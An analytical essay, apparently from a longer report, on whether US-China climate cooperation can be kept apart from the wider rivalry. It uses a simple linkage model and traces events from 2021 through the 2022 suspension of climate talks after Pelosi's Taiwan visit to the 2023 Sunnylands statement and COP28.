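Governments care less about later years than about this one. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they give to next year compared with this year. Next year's lost benefit then counts as d × b, the following year's as d² × b, and the whole series adds up to b × d/(1−d). Cooperation lasts if the gain from cheating is no larger than that sum:

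g ≤ b × d/(1−d)

If d is 0.8, then d/(1−d) is 4, so a government will keep its word as long as cheating brings no more than four years' worth of benefits.

Suppose climate is a hard issue, with a large temptation to cheat (g = 6) and a small yearly benefit (b = 1), while the rest of the relationship is easier, with g = 4 and b = 3. If the two are linked, cheating on either ends cooperation on both. A government that cheats will therefore cheat on both at once, so the gains and losses from each are added together.

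| Arrangement | One-off gain from cheating | Value of the cooperation lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate alone | 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Fails |
| Rest of the relationship alone | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Holds |
| The two linked | 10 | 4 × (1 + 3) = 16 | Both hold |
| Rest alone, after its yearly benefit falls to 1 | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Just holds |
| The two linked, after the same fall | 10 | 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 | Both fail |

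On its own, climate cooperation falls short by 2. The rest of the relationship has a surplus of 8, and linking the two lets that surplus cover the shortfall. But when relations sour and the yearly benefit of the rest drops from 3 to 1, the surplus disappears. The climate shortfall then ends cooperation on everything else too, which would just have survived without the link.

If climate is linked to other issues, cooperation on all of them breaks down when the benefit of cooperating on the other issues falls below 1.5. Without the link, cooperation on those issues would last until that benefit fell below 1. Between 1 and 1.5, linking only does harm. Above 1.5, climate cooperation survives only because of the link.

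The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China. The result also depends on the governments being unable to undo the link. If they could drop climate as soon as relations worsened, they would keep the rest of their cooperation. The model also assumes that each side notices cheating at once and never forgives it. Neither assumption is realistic for climate, where it can take years to see that a country is missing a target.

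Even so, the model supports part of what Wang Yi said. An agreement too weak to stand alone can depend on the whole relationship and collapse when that relationship deteriorates. But the collapse in the model is sudden rather than a gradual drying, because the linked arrangement holds completely at 1.5 and fails completely just below it.

Wang's link also ran in only one direction. Bad relations would end climate cooperation, but he did not suggest that broken climate promises would end cooperation on trade or anything else. Without that threat, a government tempted to cheat on climate still compares a gain of 6 with a loss of 4, and cheats. A one-way link exposes climate cooperation to every other dispute without protecting it, so the benefits that economists find in linkage do not justify Beijing's version.

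Kerry's separation would not have solved the problem in the example either, because climate cooperation fails there even when nothing interferes with it. Keeping an issue apart works only if cooperation on that issue alone is worth enough to both sides. The 2014 announcement may have met that condition, because a country has little to gain by cheating on a target close to its own plans.

### Two climate agreements in a bad year

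In 2021 the two governments issued one climate statement before Wang's remark and another after it, so that year is a test of the Chinese position.

On 18 March 2021, senior US and Chinese officials held one of their most hostile meetings in years in Anchorage, Alaska, attacking each other's governments in front of the cameras. On the eve of the meeting, Washington had announced sanctions on 24 Chinese and Hong Kong officials. DW's Chinese service reported that China had hoped Biden would reverse several of Trump's measures, including limits on sales to the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Those limits were still in place a month later, when Kerry flew to Shanghai as the first senior member of the administration to visit China.

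He and Xie issued their joint statement on 17 April. The Asia Society noted that the statement was the first official Chinese document to use the term "climate crisis", and that it named eight areas for practical cooperation, including renewable energy, farming, buildings, transport and gases other than carbon dioxide. These were mainly subjects for further work. China did not agree to a new target or to an earlier date for its emissions peak.

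*The Descent Continues* (Glaser, 2021) describes how relations kept worsening over the summer, with quarrels over Hong Kong, the origins of COVID-19, Taiwan, Xinjiang and cyberattacks. Kerry and Xie still kept talking, so a bad relationship did not prevent climate diplomacy. The April statement is also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Zhao's claim, because relations were already bad that spring.

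On 21 September, three weeks after Wang's remark, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would not build new coal-fired power plants abroad. Kerry had come to Tianjin to ask for this, and China made the commitment although Washington had not accepted the two lists or the three bottom lines. It is uncertain how much credit Kerry deserves. Before the announcement, Downie had pointed out that China had funded no new foreign coal plants that year, and that a ban would formalise "what's already happening". If he was right, Xi gave up little, and did so at a UN meeting where China could present the decision as its own.

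The second joint statement, the Glasgow declaration, surprised most observers when it came on 10 November, ten weeks after the call. The two governments promised "enhanced climate actions" in the 2020s to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. They also said they intended to set up a working group, which would have restored a standing channel like the one that began in 2013. China agreed to draw up a national plan to control methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from coal mines, gas pipes and farms, and repeated that it would "phase down" its coal use in the five years from 2026.

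Glaser (2022), in *US and Chinese Leaders Jaw-Jaw*, found the declaration "scant on details", with no specific commitments or firm deadlines. Glaser thought it mattered most as a possible sign that cooperation could deepen despite the friction. China was less forthcoming in the wider Glasgow negotiations. It did not join a pledge by more than 100 countries to cut methane by 30% by 2030, and with India it had the final text changed from a "phase out" of coal power to a "phase down".

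### Whether relations had thawed by November

Relations improved somewhat between September and November, which makes Glasgow weaker evidence against Wang than it first appears. On 9 September, eight days after the oasis remark, Biden and Xi spoke by telephone for 90 minutes, their first conversation in seven months, according to Caixin (2021). Biden proposed a summit before the end of the year. Xi did not refuse, but said the atmosphere had to improve first.

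Canada had held Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, for almost three years at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud connected with sanctions on Iran. The day after Wang spoke to Kerry, a Chinese spokesman demanded that Canada release her (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on September 2, 2021*, 2021). The US Justice Department then reached a deal with her lawyers under which she admitted making untrue statements but did not plead guilty or pay a fine. She went home on 24 September, and China freed two Canadians it had detained soon after her arrest. Chinese state television showed her homecoming live for six hours.

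In October, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Yang Jiechi in Zurich, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Wang Yi in Rome. Glaser describes both meetings as friendlier than those earlier in the year. Officials were also making progress on letting journalists return to each other's country and on the case of two Americans whom China had barred from leaving since 2018. Biden and Xi held their summit by video on 15 November, five days after the Glasgow declaration.

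These improvements came before the declaration and extended beyond climate, so they count as a thaw, though a shallow one. In early October the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, said that Trump's tariffs would stay for the time being. Biden publicly criticized Xi for not coming to Glasgow. Taiwan remained the most serious source of tension, and at the video summit Xi warned that those who play with fire get burnt. None of the disputes covered by China's demands was closer to settlement, and within a month of the declaration Washington announced that it would send no officials to the Beijing Winter Olympics.

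It is also unclear whether the thaw helped the climate talks or the talks were part of the thaw. With a summit days away, both governments had reason to want a success to show, and Kerry and Xie were the negotiators with a text nearly ready. No published account links Meng's release to the declaration. Still, a Chinese official who believed in linkage could say that China had been more helpful after the United States returned a prominent citizen, as he would have expected.

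Although the Glasgow declaration received more attention, the April statement is therefore better evidence that climate could be kept apart from the rivalry. It came about a month after a public row, when relations had not improved. However, it committed China to very little. To show that Wang was simply wrong, the two countries would have had to reach a substantial agreement while relations were at their worst, and neither document meets that standard.

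The events of 2021 do not rule out the more modest claim that bad relations limit what climate talks can achieve. Kevin Tu, an energy researcher who teaches in Beijing, took this view in *Sino-American Climate Diplomacy* (2022). He gave the attempt to isolate climate "a slim chance of success" and argued that the two countries would have to improve their general relations before they could work together closely and effectively. The thin documents of 2021 are consistent with this view but do not prove it, because the 2014 targets, which Obama and Xi announced when relations were much better, were not binding either.

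## Can a dispute over something else close the channel? The 2022 suspension

Kerry and Xie kept working together in 2021 despite bad relations between their countries. Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 was a harder test, because Taiwan is the issue Beijing is least willing to compromise on.

Pelosi visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August. As Speaker of the House she was second in line to the presidency, and no American politician of her rank had gone there since Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1997. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and objects to such visits. It had reacted mildly to Gingrich, as Shattuck recalls in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (2026), but this time its army held large exercises around the island and fired missiles over it.

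On 5 August, China's foreign ministry added eight diplomatic countermeasures. Its English text, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), lists them in this order.

| | Subject | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks between the two militaries' regional ("theater") commanders | Cancelled |
| 2 | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled |
| 3 | Meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Cancelled |
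| 4 | Cooperation on returning illegal immigrants | Suspended |
| 5 | Cooperation on legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended |
| 6 | Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended |
| 7 | Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspended |
| 8 | Talks on climate change | Suspended |

Climate was the last item on China's list of suspensions. The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) pointed out that "suspension" implied the halt could be temporary. Al-Monitor's *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022) reported that formal climate talks resumed that November. But the word did not reliably indicate how soon other cooperation would return. By Shattuck's account, it took a summit in November 2023 to restore both the suspended cooperation on drugs and the cancelled military talks.

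The ministry also suspended "cooperation" on immigration, crime and drugs, but only "talks" on climate. The Chinese text in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022) makes the same distinction. This left Chinese officials free to say, as they soon did, that they were still cooperating on climate through the United Nations.

After the hacking charges of 2014, China closed only the cyber talks, which left open how it would treat the climate talks after a graver offence. Beijing saw Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as such an offence and closed the climate talks, although the dispute had nothing to do with emissions. An unrelated dispute can therefore close a formal channel on a shared danger, even while both governments still call the danger serious.

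China had used a narrower version of this response before. After the Obama administration's first arms sale to Taiwan, in 2010, Beijing cut off contact between the two militaries for about a year. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, complained that progress had "been held hostage" only in military relations. That penalty was at least in the same field as the arms sale, but in 2022 China also suspended cooperation on policing and climate.

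### Who was punished

Kerry called the decision "disappointing and misguided" in a statement quoted by E&E News, saying it "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world", particularly developing countries. Global News quoted him as saying that no country should withhold progress on such issues "because of bilateral differences". White House national security spokesman John Kirby called the halt "fundamentally irresponsible", according to Fox News' *Kirby reacts to China's live-fire drills near Taiwan*.

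China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave Beijing's official reply in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022). Wang said that the one-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, was the "political foundation" of relations with any country. He said Pelosi had damaged that foundation with the US government's "connivance and support", so the United States would have to bear all the consequences, as China had warned long beforehand. He added that China would still take part in UN climate negotiations and pursue its own targets of peaking emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060.

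This goes further than Wang Yi's warning about the oasis and the desert. It makes all cooperation conditional on Taiwan, so climate could never be a separate issue of equal standing. But Beijing did not apply the principle evenly. The Diplomat pointed out that the list left out economic and trade talks, "arguably China's top priority in the relationship".

Pelosi, who had offended China, led one chamber of Congress and did not answer to Biden as Kerry, the climate envoy, did. Shattuck takes the Chinese message to be that progress would depend on American support for Taiwan, whether or not a president could control Congress. On those terms, an envoy could negotiate in good faith with his president's full backing and still lose the talks because of a politician neither of them controlled.

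Wang Wenbin then criticised the American record. He said that the US Supreme Court had recently limited the Environmental Protection Agency's powers to curb greenhouse gases, and that Washington was still imposing sanctions on Chinese solar companies over Xinjiang. The first point was a good one, since Obama's 2014 target had relied on the agency's powers. The wider charge of American inaction was soon out of date, because Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act that same month, with very large subsidies for clean energy.

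Kerry's complaint makes sense only if the talks were reducing emissions or soon would, while Wang's defence is strongest if they were not, since China could hardly call itself responsible after stopping talks that mattered. Kerry weakened his own case at the end of August, when he told the Financial Times that China had "generally speaking, outperformed its commitments" on climate. Inside Climate News reprinted the interview as *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*. If China was doing more than it had promised, the world was losing less from the suspension than he had said.

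His better argument was that even modest joint work would be worthwhile because the two countries were so large. Li Shuo of Greenpeace made a similar argument in Dialogue Earth's *Roundtable*, a collection of expert views from that August. He thought each country's domestic action mattered most, but that past exchanges had helped make the Paris Agreement possible and had played "a partial role" in China's decisions to aim for carbon neutrality and stop building coal plants abroad.

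### Why climate was cheap to suspend

Suspending climate talks was a good way for Beijing to punish Washington, which valued them more than Beijing did. Biden had made climate a priority and had sent Kerry to China twice in 2021, when no other cabinet-level member of his administration had gone. The Diplomat argued that Beijing had picked the subjects that mattered most to Washington, and Shattuck agrees that the Chinese government expected the closures to hurt the United States more than China.

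Halting the talks also did not change China's energy policy. China's power stations and solar factories did not depend on meetings between Kerry and Xie, and China had set its 2030 and 2060 targets itself. Xie told China Daily that the government had essentially finished the policies needed to reach them, with separate plans for energy, industry, building and transport (Hou, 2022, *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says*).

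Beijing also had little public anger to fear at home. In a 2021 survey by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, only 20% of people in China saw climate change as a major threat over the next 20 years, less than half the global average. Vision of Humanity's *What does the US-China relationship mean for climate change* concluded that significant domestic opposition to the suspension was unlikely.

The suspension was also easy to reverse. Leaving the Paris Agreement takes a year's notice, but these talks rested on no treaty, and both envoys stayed in their posts. Kerry said in August that the order had come "from the highest level" in China, and in October that a decision to resume would "come from one person", meaning Xi. With power this concentrated, China was able to close the channel within days of the visit and could reopen it just as quickly.

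The journalist Revkin wrote in *China's Climate Cutoff* that the halt looked like "an artful dodge" that spared Beijing from discussing its surge in approvals for new coal plants. Avoiding that discussion may have been a welcome side effect, but it is a weak explanation for the decision, because climate was one of eight items in a response to a specific event. Xie still had to defend the new plants to reporters at the UN climate conference in Egypt that November.

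What China stood to lose explains its suspension of climate talks better than it explains the whole list of contacts it cut off. The military talks existed to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, which threatened China as much as the United States, yet China cancelled them in the middle of its own military exercises. But China usually cut military contact in disputes over Taiwan, so habit may have mattered more than calculation in that case.

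Three weeks after the suspension, on 26 August, China signed an agreement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB (2022) described the deal as a first step towards full inspections of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Without such access, roughly 200 companies with a combined market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion could have faced a ban on trading in the United States, according to White & Case's *PCAOB and Chinese Authorities Sign Agreement*.

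Preparations for both the audit agreement and a new climate working group must have been well advanced when Pelosi reached Taipei. China dropped the climate group but signed the audit agreement. These two cases cannot establish a rule, but they are strong evidence against the idea that a Taiwan crisis makes Beijing shut every channel regardless of what China would lose. They also mean that cooperation China badly needed could continue despite damage to Wang Wenbin's "political foundation".

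### The price among poorer countries

The suspension's most likely harm to China was to its reputation. In UN negotiations, China presents itself as a developing country that speaks up for other developing countries, many of which are more exposed to climate change than China or the United States. American officials appealed to these countries when they criticized the suspension. Kirby mentioned the rising seas around the Pacific islands, according to Deccan Herald's *China can lower tensions over Taiwan by ending drills*. The next day, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in Manila that the Philippines, an island country, "knows how alarming this is", according to Manila Bulletin's *US hits China for suspending climate talks* (2022). VOA quoted him telling reporters that other countries were "rightly expecting us to continue to work" on matters affecting their people's lives.

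A Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that "the US cannot represent the whole world", according to China Daily. Xie argued that it was the United States that had punished developing countries. It had repudiated the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in 2001 and left the Paris Agreement in 2020, and rich countries had still not delivered the $100 billion a year in climate finance that they had promised for 2020. The reply was effective because much of it was true. In October Kerry himself blamed part of the shortfall on Trump, who had cut the American contribution to nothing.

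In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 8, 2022* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also said that more than 100 countries had reaffirmed their commitment to the one-China policy and supported China's position. That count is little evidence of their views on climate cooperation, because a government can agree that Taiwan is part of China and still want the two largest emitters to talk to each other.

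It is hard to measure how much standing China lost. The Philippine government responded to Blinken by offering to help calm the tension, which committed it to neither side. At the November conference, poorer countries asked for money to cover "loss and damage", the harm climate change is already doing to them. Xie said China fully supported their requests, while Kerry was wary of the word "compensation". The suspension had not put China at odds with those countries on the question they cared about most that month.

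The suspension did little harm in August, partly because that is a quiet month in climate diplomacy, but the harm would probably have grown with time. The halt began less than 100 days before the conference, where delegates from nearly every country would see whether the two largest emitters were speaking. Thom Woodroofe, a former climate diplomat at the Asia Society, found it "unfathomable" that the two could be in the same room with one of them unable to talk. Li wanted the talks restored before the conference began so that it would not be divisive.

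### What stopped

The suspension's main effect was to cancel the working group that the two governments had promised in Glasgow. After nine months of preparation the group had not met, and people involved had expected its first meeting in September, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi's Taiwan visit*. The Americans were thought to want methane, electricity and forests on the agenda, and the Chinese to want climate action by cities. Kerry and Xie would have overseen the group, with technical specialists leading several strands of work. Woodroofe thought this would let both sides see practical benefits, for instance by comparing ways to cut methane or speed up the adoption of electric cars.

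Accounts differ on whether meetings had been scheduled. Dialogue Earth wrote that China had cancelled bilateral meetings planned for September. A State Department spokesperson said that Kerry's team had not yet arranged its next meeting with Xie and so had no plans to change, according to Rise Up Times' *Restoring U.S.-China climate exchanges ahead of COP27*. These accounts can both be true, because the first concerns the working group and the second concerns the envoys, who had last met in Stockholm in June. The suspension mainly stopped work that was about to begin. Belinda Schäpe, a researcher at the think tank E3G, had seen little progress through these channels since Glasgow.

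China also suspended cooperation on criminal cases and drugs, which was already operating, so climate was not vulnerable only because its working group did not yet exist. Frequent contact had not protected the climate talks either. Xie had recently said that his team and Kerry's had met 31 times by video and four times in person in a single year. Kerry still described the two of them as "solid friends" after the halt, but neither man could restart the talks.

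### What carried on

The envoys stayed in touch. Kerry said in late October, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *COP27 and International Climate Action* (2022), that he had written to Xie and received a reply. They had exchanged "a few messages" about how the talks might resume, but Kerry said "we are in limbo" until Xi decided. Xie sounded more positive in Egypt, where he told reporters that unofficial exchanges with the Americans had never stopped (S&P Global, 2022).

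By then the envoys were also meeting in person. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022) reports at least three meetings in the first days of the conference, including one in a VIP room. Kerry called these "informal talks" and said there were no formal negotiations. The difference mattered because friendly messages could maintain the envoys' relationship but not commit either government to anything.

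Experts outside government also kept talking. The moderator of Kerry's October event said there had been Track II dialogues and "1.5 track" ones, which mix officials with outsiders. Kerry summed up the Chinese message in them as a general pushback against the administration's tougher policies. In August the ministry had announced the suspension as a penalty for one visit. If Kerry's summary was right, by October the Chinese side was connecting the suspension with American policy towards China as a whole.

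The evidence on research and local ties is thinner. Analysts warned in August that exchanges with Chinese state-owned companies, research institutes and industry associations might also pause if relations worsened, according to S&P Global. California had signed an agreement on cutting emissions and air pollution with China's environment ministry in 2022, and its governor renewed the partnership in Beijing in October 2023, according to the California Governor's Office's *At China's Great Wall, Momentum Builds for Climate Action* (2023). The agreement therefore survived the suspension, but its renewal doesn't show how much either side did under it in the autumn of 2022. China's list named only national-level talks with the United States.

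China also stayed in the UN process, as Wang Wenbin had said it would. Wang Yi spoke at a climate meeting of leaders in New York in September, according to S&P Global, and Xie led China's delegation in Egypt. Neither country dropped a climate target during the halt. Alex Hacbarth, another E3G analyst, had told Climate Home News in August that both governments had been acting on climate outside the talks and would continue because it was in their interest. The suspension stopped the two governments from planning together, a smaller loss than if either had stopped cutting emissions.

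The suspension may have done some harm on methane. China had promised in Glasgow to produce a national plan for controlling it, and Kerry said in October that the Americans had wanted to work with China on the plan but had lost the chance. China announced a plan at the Egyptian conference anyway. It covered oil and gas, farming and waste but left out coal mines, which Argus Media's *Cop 27* described as the world's largest single source of methane from fossil fuels, at an estimated 24 million tonnes a year. If the working group had met in September, American specialists might have persuaded their counterparts to include the mines. But Beijing had its own reasons to leave them out, because heat and drought had strained China's electricity supply that summer and pushed its coal use close to a record.

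## Did the channel need a wider thaw to reopen? From Bali to Sunnylands

Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, on 14 November 2022, for the first time in person since Biden took office. Their climate envoys, Kerry and Xie, were still waiting for the presidents' approval to hold formal talks. The two had been talking in Egypt without agendas, notes or decisions, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*.

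The two governments described the result in Bali differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) said the presidents agreed to "empower key senior officials" to work on climate change, debt relief, health and food supplies. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reported a narrower agreement to work together for the success of the conference in Egypt. The ministry did not mention the suspension, and S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) noted that China announced no climate talks beyond that conference.

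Nobody formally lifted the suspension. Climate Home News' *Cop27 bulletin* concluded that the envoys could now hold formal talks, but that the working group the two governments had promised in Glasgow had not automatically been restored. Al-Monitor reported that by 19 November Xie was calling his talks with Kerry "candid, friendly, positive".

Bali is strong evidence that the leaders controlled the channel, since the envoys were at the same conference but could not negotiate until their presidents had met. It is weaker evidence that China was using the talks to extract something, because the closure ended after a little over three months without any known American concession on another issue. At the meeting, Biden raised Xinjiang, Tibet, Hong Kong and Taiwan, Xi called Taiwan the "first red line", and their disputes over trade and technology did not change.

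### A balloon, a stroke and an invitation

Kerry and Xie held a virtual meeting in January 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could US climate envoy John Kerry be channel for communications with China*. Xie then had what Kerry called "something of a stroke" and could not work for about six weeks. At nearly the same time, in February, the US military shot down a Chinese balloon over American territory. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was monitoring the weather. Secretary of State Blinken's trip to China, which the presidents had agreed on in Bali, did not go ahead.

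In April, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, in California. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society thought that holding the meeting in McCarthy's home state, rather than in Washington or Taipei, made it less provocative to Beijing.

China did not announce another suspension of the climate talks over either event. Later in April Xie invited Kerry to China, as Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks* reported. Blinken had still not made his trip, which suggests that climate talks could move forward before the whole relationship was improving.

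It was only an invitation, though. Kerry said he hoped the two sides could now move forward but called this "purely speculative". He went to Beijing in July, after Blinken and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had both visited. Xie's illness also makes the quiet months after January hard to interpret, because the talks might have slowed even without the balloon.

### Three days in Beijing without a joint text

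Kerry's visit from 16 to 19 July 2023 brought the first substantive climate talks since the suspension, according to a Guardian report cited in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* (2023). He negotiated at length with Xie and also met Premier Li Qiang, Vice-President Han Zheng and Wang Yi. The talks covered methane and how to burn less coal by adding more renewable energy to the power supply.

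Axios' *U.S.-China climate talks are back on track* (2023) reported that the two sides issued no joint statement but planned more rounds of talks before COP28, that year's UN climate conference in Dubai. Li Shuo of Greenpeace told Axios that a starting point should be judged "by what it starts, not what it concludes".

Kerry again called climate a "free-standing" challenge. He also told Chinese officials that working together on it could redefine the troubled relationship, according to DW's *Climate could reset US-China relations, says US envoy* (2023). In making that second argument, he conceded that climate was tied to the relationship, as he had in his reported reply to Wang Yi in 2021. Wang now told him that climate cooperation was advancing "under the overall climate of China and the United States", as quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of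 China-US cooperation, John Kerry says* (2023).

Xi did not meet Kerry. Higher-ranking Chinese officials chose instead to meet former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who visited Beijing at about the same time, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, July 27, 2023* (2023).

While Kerry was in Beijing, Xi told a national conference on environmental protection that China's carbon goals were "unswerving" but that the way to reach them, and the pace, "should and must be determined by ourselves". Many foreign reports treated this as an answer to Kerry, who replied that nobody was dictating to anybody. But Xi was also addressing a domestic audience. In the same passage of the longer Chinese text, published in the Communist Party journal Qiushi, Xi (2023) warns officials against cutting carbon in rushed campaigns and tells them to build new energy sources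 before they dismantle old ones. He also wrote that China had to pursue the carbon goals for itself, not because others wanted it to. Qiushi published the text in mid-November, as he was meeting Biden again.

China had at least two reasons to sign nothing in July. The Diplomat (2023) argued that both governments thought Washington wanted climate cooperation more than Beijing did, so any progress would look like an American win, and that Beijing preferred to announce its commitments alone or somewhere else. Mazzocco, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry’s Visit to China* that a slow economic recovery and the fear of blackouts made China unlikely to revise its targets.

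The economic problems remained in November, when China did sign a statement, but the diplomacy had changed, since Xi was about to visit the United States. The economic worries still seem to have affected the content, because China made no new commitments on coal.

### What the Sunnylands statement added

Kerry and Xie met again from 4 to 7 November at Sunnylands, where Obama and Xi had announced the HFC deal ten years earlier. Their governments published the 25-point *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. The statement begins with a reference to the two presidents' meeting in Bali.

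Much of it repeats or extends the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), as a comparison of the main subjects shows.

| Subject | Glasgow, November 2021 | Sunnylands, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Working group on the 2020s | Intention to set it up | Decision to put it into operation under the two envoys |
| Renewable energy | Cooperation on fitting it into power grids | Support for efforts to triple world capacity by 2030, and faster growth at home |
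| Power-sector emissions | US goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035 | Both countries "anticipate" an absolute reduction in the 2020s |
| Methane | China to write a national plan | Both to carry out their plans and develop methane actions or targets for their 2035 NDCs |
| Climate targets for 2035 | Intention to file them in 2025 | Targets to cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases |
| Carbon capture | Cooperation, with no number | At least five large projects in each country by 2030 |
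| Coal | China to phase down its use in 2026–2030 | No separate promise |

The most important new promise was the one on 2035 targets. China's earlier targets had left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, according to Hultman, Cui and colleagues in *The new U.S.-China climate statement*. These gases include methane, HFCs, and nitrous oxide from farms and factories. A country with a target for carbon dioxide alone can meet it while its other emissions rise.

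China kept its Sunnylands promise to cover all greenhouse gases in its 2035 target. According to CSIS's *Assessing China's New Climate Commitments*, the target Xi announced in September 2025 was to cut net emissions of these gases across the economy by 7–10% from their peak. By then Trump was back in office and the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, so the commitment outlasted the talks. It is less clear whether the talks caused it. Eco-Business' *Q&A* on the new target described the wider coverage as something that Chinese policymakers had "long signalled". The two governments also agreed at Sunnylands only on what their targets would cover, not on a percentage cut, though they said the targets would be in line with the Paris Agreement's temperature goals.

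The sentence on electricity was also new, but its wording is noncommittal. Both countries said they would speed up renewable energy enough to replace some coal, oil and gas, and "thereby anticipate post-peaking meaningful absolute power sector emission reduction" in the 2020s. "Anticipate" here means only "expect", which is weaker even than the "intends" of 2014. Li, in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, still counted the sentence as a real advance, because China had never before been willing to discuss openly how its emissions would change after they peaked.

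The two countries measured the growth of renewables from 2020 levels, an easy baseline for China. As in 2014, China was agreeing to something that was already happening. It installed 78 gigawatts of solar power in the first half of 2023, according to official figures in Carbon Brief's July briefing, while the United States had added 20 gigawatts in all of 2022.

The line on tripling the world's renewable capacity came from a declaration by the G20, a group of large economies. Li noted that neither country committed to tripling its own capacity. He also found no "groundbreaking domestic commitment" of the kind that Obama and Xi had made, which he blamed on political constraints within each country and the state of relations between them.

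Kerry got less than he wanted on coal. China did not promise to phase it out or to stop building coal-fired power stations, which had been a sticking point for months, according to Dialogue Earth's *China and US agree to accelerate substitution of fossil fuels*. Hultman and colleagues put the coal capacity then under construction in China at more than 130 gigawatts. The Sunnylands statement does not even repeat the Glasgow sentence about phasing down coal use, which remained in force only because the two governments reaffirmed the Glasgow declaration as a whole.

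In the Sunnylands statement, China agreed to set targets covering all greenhouse gases. The United States had long asked for this, as Seligsohn and Mazzocco noted in CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*. In the same text, perhaps in return, Washington acknowledged the expectation that rich countries would deliver their $100 billion a year in climate finance, a difficult subject in American politics. Both concessions concerned climate, as in 2014, and no published account of the negotiations describes a concession on Taiwan or technology.

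### From Sunnylands to Dubai

COP28 ended in December 2023 with a decision on the first "global stocktake", the review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Kerry and Xie had written a long paragraph on what this decision should contain, and the final decision includes several of their points.

The decision matched the Sunnylands text most closely on targets. The two envoys wanted it to encourage 2035 targets that covered whole economies and all greenhouse gases, and it did. It was stricter in one respect, since it encouraged targets in line with 1.5°C of warming, while the Sunnylands text kept the looser wording of the Paris Agreement.

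The decision also included the goal of tripling renewable capacity by 2030. The Sunnylands statement deserves less credit for this goal, because the G20 had already endorsed the idea and more than 100 countries backed it in Dubai. The statement probably did make it harder for China to object.

The conference went further on fossil fuels than Kerry and Xie had, since their "substitution for coal, oil and gas generation" applied only to electricity. The Dubai decision called on countries to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems as a whole, the first time a UN climate conference had done so. It also included a goal of doubling the rate of energy efficiency improvement, a subject Li had noticed was missing from the Sunnylands text. Seligsohn and Mazzocco were right that the statement would improve the atmosphere in Dubai, but too cautious in expecting it not to lead to major new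 outcomes.

### Whether the leaders or the climate envoys went first

Climate talks may have resumed only because Biden and Xi decided to steady the whole relationship, or they may have come first and helped to improve it, as Kerry hoped. If they were part of a general repair, they should have resumed at about the same time as the other contacts that China closed in August 2022. By Shattuck's account, the drug and military talks did not resume until the November 2023 summit.

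| Contact that China halted in 2022 | Presidents agreed to resume | Officials then met |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between the climate envoys | November 2022 | November 2022 |
| Climate working group | November 2023 | May 2024, in Washington |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Military maritime talks | November 2023 | April 2024 |
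| Talks between theater commanders | November 2023 | September 2024 |

The envoys were therefore back in formal talks a year before the presidents restored the drug and military channels. Climate cooperation also went further in November 2023, when Kerry and Xie produced a detailed joint text. Each government issued its own account of what the presidents had agreed on other subjects, including new talks on AI.

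The other channels, however, had their own obstacles. The United States had imposed sanctions on Li Shangfu, China's defence minister for most of 2023, and Beijing would not let him hold talks with his American counterpart while they remained. On drugs, China wanted Washington to lift trade restrictions on a police forensic institute, and Washington did so the day after the summit. Drug cooperation thus resumed alongside a concession on another issue, a clear case of issue linkage. Nobody has reported a similar concession for climate. Climate cooperation may have returned early because restoring it required little sacrifice, just as suspending it had.

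Whether climate talks resumed first also depends on what counts as resuming. The climate envoys were the first to talk again, but the working group, the body the suspension had actually stopped, met in Washington four months after the drug and defence officials held their own meetings.

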